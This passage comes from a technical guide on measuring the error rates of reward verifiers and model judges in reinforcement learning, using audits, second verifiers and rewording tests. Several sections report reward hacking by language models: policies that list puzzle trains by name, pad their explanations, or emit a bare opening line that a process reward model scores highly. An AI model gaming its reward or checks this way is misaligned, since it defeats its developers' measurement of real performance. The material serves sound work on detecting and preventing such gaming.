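| Three verifiers, one population | 7 | 7 |
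| Four verifiers, one population | 15 | 9 |

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate the error rates of two tests from their results in two populations. For verifiers, the method requires that the populations have different shares of correct responses and that each verifier's error rates are the same in both. A verifier's acceptance rate then differs between the populations by its J (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) times the difference in the share correct. Dividing one verifier's difference in acceptance rate by the other's therefore gives the ratio of their Js, and the frequency with which both accept provides the remaining information needed to find the error rates. If the shares are equal, neither acceptance rate changes and the method cannot estimate the error rates. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease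 in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) warns that the method can also perform very poorly when the shares are only similar.

The equations have a second solution, in which right and wrong are swapped and every J changes sign. The tester rules it out by assuming that one verifier has a positive J.

Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated false negative rates of 3.4% and 3.1%. An earlier study of 362 patients with confirmed tuberculosis had found similar rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, but that study can't be used to check the false positive rates. Hui and Walter consider independence a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but it is less clearly reasonable for two skin tests.

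*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the same method to computer classifiers. Two suitable populations are hard to find for verifiers. Easy and hard problems have different shares of correct responses, but the verifiers' error rates may differ between them too. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest quarter. Splitting the problems at random would equalize the shares of correct responses as well as the error rates. Using three verifiers on one population avoids this problem if the tester can find a third whose errors are independent of the other two verifiers' errors.

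Verifiers A and B in the table above don't satisfy the independence assumption. Independent verifiers with their error rates would both reject about 3 of the 400 correct rollouts, but A and B both reject 20. Suppose the tester adds a second population in which 10% of rollouts are correct, and A and B treat correct and wrong rollouts just as before. Solving Hui and Walter's equations gives these estimates:

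| | True FPR | Estimated FPR | True FNR | Estimated FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 4.2% | 10.0% | 5.4% |
| B | 1.7% | 0.8% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

The estimates are too low because the method counts as wrong most of the correct rollouts that both verifiers reject. The tester can't detect this from the fit, since six unknowns fit six observed frequencies exactly and leave none to test the assumption that the verifiers' errors are uncorrelated. Lewis and Torgerson explain that a tester can add terms for correlated errors, but each term needs another observed frequency. Using four verifiers would leave six frequencies available for such terms.

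Newer tools rely on similar assumptions. Weaver, from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), combines model judges and reward models without labels, and *FUSE* (2026) is designed to do the same. According to *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026), which adapts Weaver, the method assumes that the verifiers' votes are independent given a response's correctness, and it estimates their error rates from their individual and pairwise votes. Its estimates could therefore go wrong in the same way.

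A tester who doubts that the verifiers' errors are independent can estimate a range for A's error rate instead of a single value. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) takes this approach to medical tests whose errors may be dependent. For verifiers, the tester can rearrange the earlier equation as e_A = d − e_B + 2w. If an audit has shown that B misjudges 4% of responses, and the verifiers disagree on 6%, then A misjudges between 2% and 10%, because w can be anything from 0 to 4%. If the tester can also argue that A repeats at least half of B's errors, the range narrows to between 6% and 10%, which contains A's true rate in the example, 7%.

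### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

Verifiers often share the parts that fail. Xin's cascade and cobi-inc's grader both call SymPy, so an expression that SymPy can't handle may cause both to fail. Checkers that use the same answer key will also tend to agree when the key is wrong, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

Verifiers written by different people can also make the same errors. Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently and found that they do not.

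For model judges, the most detailed measurements come from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority label of 100 human annotators. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent judges, where k is the size of the panel:

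$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

If the nine judges had erred independently, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Their unanimous labels were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if errors were independent. A tester who skips every rollout on which a panel agrees could therefore miss many errors.

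Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Kohli also tried Dawid-Skene, a standard method for estimating annotators' error rates without ground-truth labels. Its combined verdicts were right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than the majority vote.

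Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, which could make judges err together. But the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses. None of the tasks involved comparing a mathematical answer with a reference, which leaves judges less room for interpretation and could lower the correlation. Some of the judges, such as GPT-4o, also have newer replacements.

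More recent evidence suggests that verifiers still make correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found such errors between general language models and a different class of judge called decision models, including when it used each vendor's higher-tier model. The judges agreed with each other more than with the labels, a warning sign that a tester can look for on a small labelled sample.

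A judge can also share errors with the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from the same provider. In training, a policy would earn reward for the mistakes it shares with the judge, and a second judge from the same family might well accept them too. Giving the judge a reference answer should reduce this effect, because the judge would no longer have to rely on its own answer.

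A rule-based checker and a model judge are probably a better pair than two model judges, because a parser's failures have little in common with a judge's misreadings. However, both still use the same answer key.

### Comparing a loose verifier with a strict one

Another way to choose the second verifier is to write a stricter version of the first. Ray did this for arithmetic answers, code and tool calls, deliberately putting common bugs into the loose versions. The loose arithmetic verifier accepted a response if the first number in it was right. The loose code verifier ran only the tests visible to the policy and accepted a program that printed the expected text instead of computing it. The loose tool-call verifier checked only that the required fields were present.

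On constructed responses, the loose verifiers had average FPRs of 83.2% for arithmetic, 86.9% for tool calls and 55.7% for code. The strict versions accepted none of the same wrong responses. As with rewrites, these rates don't estimate how often a verifier errs on real rollouts.

Ray then added the strict checks one at a time and measured the FPR after each:

| Task | Loose version | FPR after each added check |
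|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83.3% | Marked final answer 23.3%; no contradictory answers 23.3%; tight numerical match 0% |
| Tool calls | 87.4% | Right tool 74.8%; right values 37.4%; no extra fields 24.8%; no duplicate fields 12.4%; nothing but the call 0% |
| Code | 55.0% | Right return value 26.0%; hidden tests 0%; right function name 0%; time limit 0% |

A table like this shows which repairs help, but the results depend on the order of the repairs. The checks on function names and time limits seem useless for code only because the earlier checks had already removed every false positive. They might have removed some if they had run earlier.

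The strict verifier is only a proxy for correctness, as Ray acknowledges. Its false positive rate of zero applies to these constructed cases, which test the same bugs that Ray wrote it to fix. The main tests for tool calls and code also contained no correct responses, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored just as well. A separate test of 20 programs partly addresses this problem. The strict code verifier accepted all 4 correct programs and rejected all 16 wrong ones, while the loose version accepted all 20.

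Ray also ran a stricter verifier, built on SymPy, on the 100 arithmetic answers that Math-Verify had judged. It accepted all 40 correct answers and rejected all the wrong ones, including the 10 that Math-Verify had accepted. But it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, while Math-Verify could parse 90. Its FPR may be lower partly because it handles fewer formats, which could lead it to reject correct answers in more varied rollouts.

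The loose verifiers' errors were easy to find by trial and error. A search that chose from a fixed set of response templates, with only the reward as feedback, found a rewarded wrong answer within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials. Another simple learning procedure reached an average reward of 0.97 on arithmetic, while the strict verifier accepted only 17% of its responses. Neither procedure trained a language model, so these results don't directly show how quickly RLVR would find such errors.

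### One run, three results

The choice of verifier can affect whether a training run appears to work. In one small experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct trained on 100 GSM8K problems, with rewards from a lenient extractor that could accept a response if the right number appeared anywhere in its working. Accuracy rose from 38% to 50% by that measure, but only from 26% to 34% under an extractor that reads just the last number in each response. The share of responses that put the answer in tags, as the prompt instructed, fell from 39% to 6%. A strict extractor that reads only the tags could therefore have accepted at most 6% of responses at the end, and the run would have looked like a failure.

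Labels help decide which measure to believe. On 500 responses, with a language model identifying each final answer, the three extractors made these errors:

| Extractor | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 57 of 360 | 5 of 140 |
| Last number | 5 of 360 | 12 of 140 |
| Tags only | 2 of 360 | 96 of 140 |

The last-number extractor was the most reliable overall, so the modest gain is the most believable result. But this was a single run with a small evaluation set, and the error rates may have changed as the model learned to write differently.

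### Comparing a verifier with an exact oracle

In most of these comparisons, the trusted check is imperfect. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The policy must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so the program can work out which features caused the decision. The true reward is mainly a score from 0 to 1 that falls if the policy omits relevant features or cites irrelevant ones.

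The researchers then weakened this exact verifier in seven ways and tested each version before training. Their main measure was *selection error*, the probability that a verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no verdicts on one correct and one wrong response, selection error equals (FPR + FNR)/2, or (1 − J)/2, so a value of 0.5 corresponds to a J of 0.

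They next trained a model with 4 billion parameters against each version for 150 steps, starting from a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs:

| Verifier | Selection error before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
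| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only whether the cited features suffice | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The verifier that checks whether the cited features suffice to settle the decision can be exploited because it does not penalize extra features. The policy learned to pad its explanations, and in one example it cited eight features when only three mattered. In the first run, this verifier's average score on held-out cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

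The verifier that checks only the decision failed differently. The policy almost always named the right decision, so all the rollouts in a group usually earned the same reward and had zero advantage. The policy therefore learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. This explains why the verifier with the highest selection error did not produce the worst final score.

The disagreement rate would have poorly predicted the harm to training. Deleting one important rule from a verifier's copy of the access rules changed 10.1% of all decisions, but the verifier's selection error was only 0.042. Two training runs against verifiers with a deleted rule ended at 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as with the exact verifier, even though these verifiers scored the explanations far too low. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so ranking rollouts in the wrong order affects training, but scoring them all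 too low by the same amount does not.

Arunkumar and colleagues also conclude that verifiers that score too high do more damage than verifiers that score too low when selection error and the share of steps that teach the policy something are the same. They first fitted this relationship to runs that had already finished. It reappeared when they repeated the experiment with different software and models, but the estimated ratio of 3.2 had an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The padding flaw also caused harm in all ten repeat runs, and in seven the harm exceeded two standard errors. But the flaw lowered the true score by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

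## Testing whether rewarded responses survive changes that should not matter

A tester with only one verifier can still test it by taking a policy response that the verifier accepted, changing something that doesn't affect the response's correctness, and running the verifier again.

### Renaming the trains in a puzzle

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of this kind called *isomorphic perturbation testing*. The paper used logic puzzles from SLR-Bench, a computer-generated benchmark that *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) introduced for training and testing language models. Each puzzle describes several trains by the properties of their cars, such as color and length, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The policy must write a rule that explains the labels.

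Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is a general rule, such as "a train with a red car goes east". But the policy could write "train0 goes east", which labels both trains correctly without explaining anything.

The ordinary verifier accepts both answers because it only checks that an answer labels every train in the puzzle correctly. Comparing an answer's text with a reference rule would not work well, since many differently written rules are logically equivalent.

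The test keeps the response fixed and renames the objects in the puzzle. For example, train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, but the color red keeps its name. The new puzzle is *isomorphic* to the old one, meaning it has the same structure under different names. The red-car rule still gives the right labels, but the answer "train0 goes east" fails because no train is called train0 anymore.

Let V(H, T) be 1 if the verifier accepts response H on task T, and let Φ(T) be the renamed task. Then H is a *shortcut* if

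$$V(H, T) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad V(H, \Phi(T)) = 0$$

Applying this criterion requires no human labels or access to the model's reasoning. If the contract requires a rule about the trains' properties, every shortcut found this way is a certified false positive of the verifier.

Some shortcuts are hard to spot by eye. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote a rule that looked general but only checked whether a train had one of several named cars. Each car belongs to a single train, so the rule was equivalent to a list of trains. Renaming breaks it just as easily as it breaks an explicit list.

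### Which models wrote shortcuts

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers, and counted the shortcuts. The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons before answering.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
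| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Ministral-3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shortcuts were much more common on difficult puzzles, with 459 of the 500 shortcuts in the table falling in the medium and hard tiers. GPT-5-mini also took more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort, rising from 0 at low to 32 at medium and 84 at high. These counts come from the paper's text, but its table adds up to 83 at high effort.

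These counts also show that a verifier's FPR can depend heavily on the policy. On the hard puzzles, GPT-5-nano gave a rule that survived renaming in only 3% of its responses, but the ordinary verifier would have accepted about 77% of them. If the renamed check is treated as the trusted one, the ordinary verifier's FPR was about 76% on GPT-5-nano's responses and zero on GPT-4o's responses to the same puzzles.

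Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but the evidence is mixed. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and OLMo-3 32B wrote no shortcuts despite RLVR training. Its successor, OLMo-3.1, had a longer RLVR run and wrote 13 shortcuts. This fits their explanation, but 13 is a small number.

The same research group's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, from AIML-TUDA, has a wider set of results that makes the pattern look narrower. Of 56 combinations of model and effort setting, 30 produced no shortcuts. One of these used a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 81% of the puzzles properly. All seven combinations with more than 13 shortcuts used OpenAI models, including o3 Mini with 140, though the later GPT-5.4 Mini had none. This suggests that the cause may be how OpenAI trained certain models, for example on similar puzzles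 with a weak verifier, rather than RLVR in general.

The effect of reasoning effort also varies. GPT-5-nano wrote 70 shortcuts at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B wrote 4, 57 and 11. Perhaps some extra reasoning helps a model find the shortcut, and even more helps it solve more puzzles properly. GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy rose from 55% at medium effort to 67.5% at high.

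### Training with and without the renamed check

To test whether the verifier itself can cause shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each. The ordinary verifier rewarded one copy, and a verifier that renamed the objects before checking answers rewarded the other. Everything else was the same, and the researchers tracked both verifiers' scores in both runs.

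With the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles leveled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

The runs differed only in the verifier, so this is good evidence that training with a weak verifier can lead a policy to list examples. But there was only one run per verifier, on a fairly small model. Like the counts above, the result also comes from a single benchmark, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other kinds of reasoning.

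The repair is easy when a task's names can be changed freely. SLR-Bench supplies both checking programs for every puzzle, according to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, a public tool for running the test. A developer who uses renaming in a reward should probably pick new names at random each time. The leaderboard's example changes train0 to iso_t0, and a policy could in principle learn that fixed pattern and list the new names.

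### A shortcut that survives renaming

The near-zero gap in the second run shows that the policy did not learn to list trains by name. It can't rule out shortcuts that both verifiers accept. Consider this puzzle:

| Train | Direction | Its only car |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | East | Red, short, solid walls |
| train1 | East | Red, long, railings |
| train2 | West | Blue, short, solid walls |
| train3 | West | Blue, long, railings |

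A policy could answer that a train goes east if it has a short red car with solid walls or a long red car with railings. This answer contains no names, so it survives renaming. But it only lists the features of the two eastbound trains. If a new train has a long red car with solid walls, this answer predicts west, while the red-car rule predicts east.

Every puzzle that has a proper solution also has a list like this. A rule about properties can separate the trains only if no eastbound train has exactly the same properties as a westbound one. A complete description of each eastbound train then fits no westbound train, so the list of those descriptions passes both verifiers. The accuracy figures could therefore include some memorized answers.

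The prompt in Helff, Omar and colleagues' benchmark asks for the shortest correct rule, so the list breaks the instructions, but the verifier doesn't enforce that requirement. One remedy is to limit the rule's length, since the number of conditions in the generator's rule is known and a list of descriptions gets longer with every eastbound train.

Another remedy is to generate new trains, label them with the hidden rule, and run the policy's answer on them. The list would fail on most new eastbound trains, but this test could also reject honest answers. If the only eastbound train has a short red car and the only westbound train has a long blue one, "short" explains the labels as well as "red". The benchmark's first five levels mostly avoid this problem by making the trains differ only in properties that the hidden rule uses, but later levels choose the properties at random.

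In the project's test code, lukashelff also tries the answer "a train goes east if it is not westbound", which passes the ordinary check by reading the labels stored in the checking program. Renaming the trains alone would not break this answer, because the renamed trains would keep their labels. The test catches it only because the second program also leaves "westbound" undefined, so the answer classifies every train as eastbound. The code has no test for a list of properties.

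A metamorphic relation catches only the shortcuts that it breaks, so it makes sense to start by listing the ways a policy could earn the reward without doing the task. The next step is to find, for each one, a change that would make that shortcut fail but leave a proper answer correct.

### Rewording what a model judge reads

Rewording is the closest equivalent to renaming for a model judge. If the reward is for correctness, a paraphrase of a response should get the same score as the original.

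Whether this relation holds depends on what the judge is supposed to score. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that layout may be irrelevant when judging factual faithfulness but relevant when judging professionalism. Added detail should lower a score for concision but can raise one for coverage. They require three things of every test case: the planned change must suit the judge's criterion, the generated text must make that change, and the expected effect on the score must apply to that particular text. A "paraphrase" that accidentally corrects an arithmetic mistake fails the second check, and raising the score in response is not a judging error.

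In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) provide ready-made tests that paraphrase a response, change its layout, or make it longer or shorter. They tried these on four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On two of the three benchmarks with both kinds of test, layout changes such as extra spaces and blank lines disrupted the judges more than paraphrases did. Most tests used only ten responses, so one changed verdict moves a result by 10 percentage points.

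Reward models that rank responses have similar weaknesses. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 changes to pairs of responses and checked whether each model still preferred the better one. In the mathematics pairs, the better response always put its answer in a box, and the worse one always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, which suggests the model had relied partly on the box.

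Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. On the harder chat questions, this cut the average loss of accuracy after a change from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy on the unchanged questions from 70.6% to 66.4%. Strangely, the loss from paraphrases fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, and nearly all the improvement was on other changes.

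A judge that gives every response the same score would pass all of these rewording tests, so a test set also needs changes that should alter the score. Dev and colleagues include one that rewrites a good response so that it clearly breaks the scoring rules. Generated cases of this kind need checking by hand. When the researchers generated violations in records of AI agents' actions, reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16.

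In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that verifiers were also highly sensitive to whether they received only the extracted final answer or the whole response. Tests should therefore use the same input format as training.

### Rewording after training against a process reward model

A *process reward model* scores each step of a response's reasoning instead of only the final answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) first tested two such models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on fixed responses. Rephrasing the responses changed their scores, which run from 0 to 1, by an average of only 0.02 and 0.01 respectively, so style seemed to have little effect on either model's scores.

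The results were less reassuring for changes that should have lowered the score. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered the score by 0.78 with the Qwen model but by only 0.15 with Skywork. Deleting the question lowered it by just 0.07 with the Qwen model, although nobody can tell whether a solution is right without knowing the problem.

The researchers then used GRPO to train a small policy on AIME problems, with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the Skywork model. The training reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. Next they rephrased the trained policy's responses to problems from a different year, keeping the mathematics the same:

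| Responses scored | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to stylistic habits that the policy learned because the reward model scored them highly. Some of the drop could come from the rephrasing itself, so rephrasing the untrained policy's responses too would have been a useful control.

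The other 57% of the gain, which Tiwari and colleagues call the content component, may not reflect correct mathematics, because the policy gets almost every problem wrong. Rephrasing a response removes the reward it received for style, but a wrong solution can still be rewarded however it is worded.

The earlier test on fixed responses did not predict this, possibly because it used the larger Skywork model or because the policy had not yet learned the style that the reward model favored. A rewording test is therefore worth repeating on rollouts from later in training.

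In a second run, the policy was trained against the Qwen reward model. Within 100 steps it was earning the maximum reward, and its accuracy had fallen to zero. It had learned to answer every problem with only an opening line announcing a step-by-step solution. This reward model scores a response by its worst step, so a line without any mathematics contains no errors to lower the score. The model had looked robust before training because an automated search had failed to find text that would raise its scores on flawed solutions. Rewording the responses would probably miss this failure too, since a paraphrase of the opening line would presumably earn the same reward. Gupta and Joshi report that judges have accepted responses with no content, so blank responses belong in the test set.

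## Building a labelled audit set and estimating error rates

To estimate a verifier's false positive and false negative rates on the responses that the policy generates, a tester needs the trusted check's verdicts on a random sample of rollouts, called the *audit set*. Rewrites, second verifiers and rewording can expose a verifier's errors, but they don't give these rates.

The procedure goes like this:

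1. Save a batch of rollouts from the current policy, along with the verifier's verdict on each. If the training program gives zero reward after a crash, count the crash as a rejection but record it separately.
2. Split the batch into accepted and rejected rollouts, and draw a random sample from each group.
3. Shuffle the two samples together and remove the verdicts.
4. Run the trusted check on every sampled response, using one written definition of "correct".
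5. Scale the results up to the size of each group, then calculate the FPR and FNR.

The rollouts should come from the current policy because a verifier can be much better at judging one model than another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested model judges on answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a mediocre J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09, close to guessing, for answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, J was 0.52 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, a difference that could be due to chance.

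Labelling only accepted rollouts and a few suspicious-looking rejected ones distorts the estimated error rates, a problem medical researchers call *verification bias*. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of three screening tests for prostate cancer in 403 men. Doctors offered a biopsy to anyone with a positive result. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, prompted by a lesion that separate software had spotted. The trial therefore has almost no evidence about cancers that all three tests missed. The usual advice is to biopsy a random share of the people who test negative, and the equivalent for a verifier is to label a random share of its rejections.

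The trial's staff ran each test without knowing the results of the others. Hiding the verdicts in step 3 serves the same purpose, because a labeller who knows the verifier accepted a response may read it less critically.

The same trusted check should judge both the accepted and the rejected rollouts. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both error rates look too low. For a reward function, this could happen if an expert read the accepted rollouts and a cheaper model labelled the rejected ones.

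### Weighting the labels back to the whole batch

Take the 1,000 rollouts from the first section. Before labelling, the tester knows only that the verifier accepted 390 and rejected 610. Suppose the tester labels 200 from each group:

| Group | Labelled | Verifier errors found | Share | Scaled up to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 accepted | 200 | 16 wrong | 8.0% | 31.2 wrong, 358.8 correct |
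| 610 rejected | 200 | 13 correct | 6.5% | 39.7 correct, 570.3 wrong |

The last column fills in the table of verdicts, and the two rates follow:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{31.2}{31.2 + 570.3} \approx 5.2\% \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{39.7}{39.7 + 358.8} \approx 10.0\%$$

The true FPR is 5% and the true FNR is 10%. If the tester had pooled the 400 labels without scaling them, the FPR would have been 16 of 203, or 7.9%, and the FNR 13 of 197, or 6.6%. Pooling distorts both rates because the audit labelled about half of the accepted rollouts but only a third of the rejected ones.

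The distortion gets worse as the sampling gets more uneven. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans but only 40 of the 400 with normal ones. The biopsied patients alone give estimates of 9% for missed cases and 42% for false alarms among healthy people. After weighting, the estimates are 43% for missed cases and 9% for false alarms.

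Unweighted figures also appear in work on verifiers. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, a follow-up to the audit of answer checkers, Xin (2026) had two people label 5,556 responses and compared several checkers with their labels. Xin deliberately oversampled rare answer forms. Intervals and tuples, for example, made up 13% of the labels but were the main answer form in only 0.6% of rollout groups. Exact string matching agreed with 75.9% of the labels, but this is a plain average over the sample, so it doesn't estimate how often string matching is right on the policy's output.

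Weighting works only if the labelled rollouts are a random sample of their group. If the tester picks the rejected responses that look most likely to be correct, the 6.5% in the table and the FNR will both be too high. Suspicious cases are still worth reading, but they belong in a separate list.

### Intervals, and what finding no errors means

Another sample of 200 might have contained 11 wrong responses or 21. A confidence interval gives the range of true shares that are reasonably consistent with the count. Wilson's interval is a good choice for audits. For an observed share p̂ among n labels, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

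$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the shares within each group, this gives intervals of 5.0% to 12.6% for 16 wrong responses among 200 and 3.8% to 10.8% for 13 correct responses among 200. Applying the weighting to the endpoints gives roughly 3.3% to 7.9% for the FPR and 6.1% to 15.5% for the FNR. Both ranges are slightly too narrow because each calculation holds the other group's share fixed.

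A *bootstrap* avoids this problem. The tester redraws each labelled sample at random with replacement, recalculates both rates, repeats this several thousand times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

The simpler textbook interval, p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on an approximation that fails for small samples and rare errors. If the tester finds no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the verifier is certain to be perfect. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing against this approximation in small evaluations, compared methods on 80,000 simulated datasets of 3 to 100 items. At the smallest sizes, only Wilson's interval and Bayesian intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

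When an audit finds no errors, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper bound on the true share of errors, p. The probability of finding no errors in n labels is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. With no errors in 300 labels, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%. Wilson's upper limit for the same result is 1.3%, because it leaves 2.5% of the probability above the limit instead of 5%.

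The bound applies to the group that the labels came from. If none of the 200 labelled rollouts had been correct, up to 1.5% of the 610 rejected rollouts could still be correct. That is about 9 rollouts, so the FNR could be as high as 2.5%.

The FNR is especially hard to estimate when the policy is weak. In the first section's second example, the policy gets only 100 of 1,000 rollouts right, and the verifier rejects 865 rollouts, of which 10 are correct. A sample of 200 rejections should contain two or three of those. Each one that the tester finds stands for more than four in the batch:

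| Correct responses found in 200 rejections | Estimated FNR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 12.6% |

The true rate is 10%, and there is about a 7% chance of finding none. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published medical research. One study of a cervical cancer test checked 122 of its 435 participants and reported, after weighting, that the test missed no cases. A single missed case among those 122 would have raised the estimate from 0% to 30%. A tester in this position should label more rejections or report the interval without the point estimate.

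A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. For example, Xin gives a Wilson interval of 14.1% to 18.1% for the share of off-by-one answers that one checker accepted, but that share depends entirely on how many reference answers in the test set are 10,000 or more.

### Shares that are easy to mistake for error rates

Xu and colleagues re-graded 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. This percentage is a share of rejected responses only, but the abstract of their TinyV paper describes it as over 38% of model-generated responses. Xin refers to "reported false-negative rates near 38%", which is probably the same figure passed on through another paper. The false-negative rate (FNR) is instead the share of all correct responses, accepted or rejected, that the verifier rejected.

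The study's numbers allow a rough lower bound on the FNR. The researchers sampled four responses to each of a little over 250,000 problems, or about a million in total. The verifier rejected 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer, so it accepted at most about 780,000. It was wrong to reject 87,000 of them, so the FNR is at least 87/(87 + 780), or about 10%. The FNR could be well above that if many of the remaining responses were wrong or had no box.

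Xu and colleagues report several more figures of this kind, each with its own denominator:

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 38.5% | Correct responses that the verifier rejected | Rejected responses |
| 42.1% | Prompts with at least one such response | Prompts with a rejected response |
| About 20% | Correct rollouts that the verifier rejected | Rollouts in training, on average |
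| 46.7% | Prompts with at least one such rollout by the end of training | Prompts in one training set |

None of these figures is a false negative rate. The last one cannot fall during training, because a prompt stays in the count once the verifier has wrongly rejected an answer to it. The two training figures also come from runs on problems the researchers chose for their difficulty.

The share of rejected responses that are correct can also be lower than the FNR. In the 1,000-rollout table, 40 of the 610 rejected responses are correct (6.6%), while the FNR is 10%.

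A rate computed only over accepted responses can mislead in a similar way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares policies trained on weak and on stronger unit tests. About 82% of the programs that passed the weak tests also passed the extra ones, which makes the policy trained on the weak tests look good. Over all rollouts in one model family, however, only 50.0% of that policy's programs passed both sets of tests, while 50.4% of the other policy's programs passed the extra tests.

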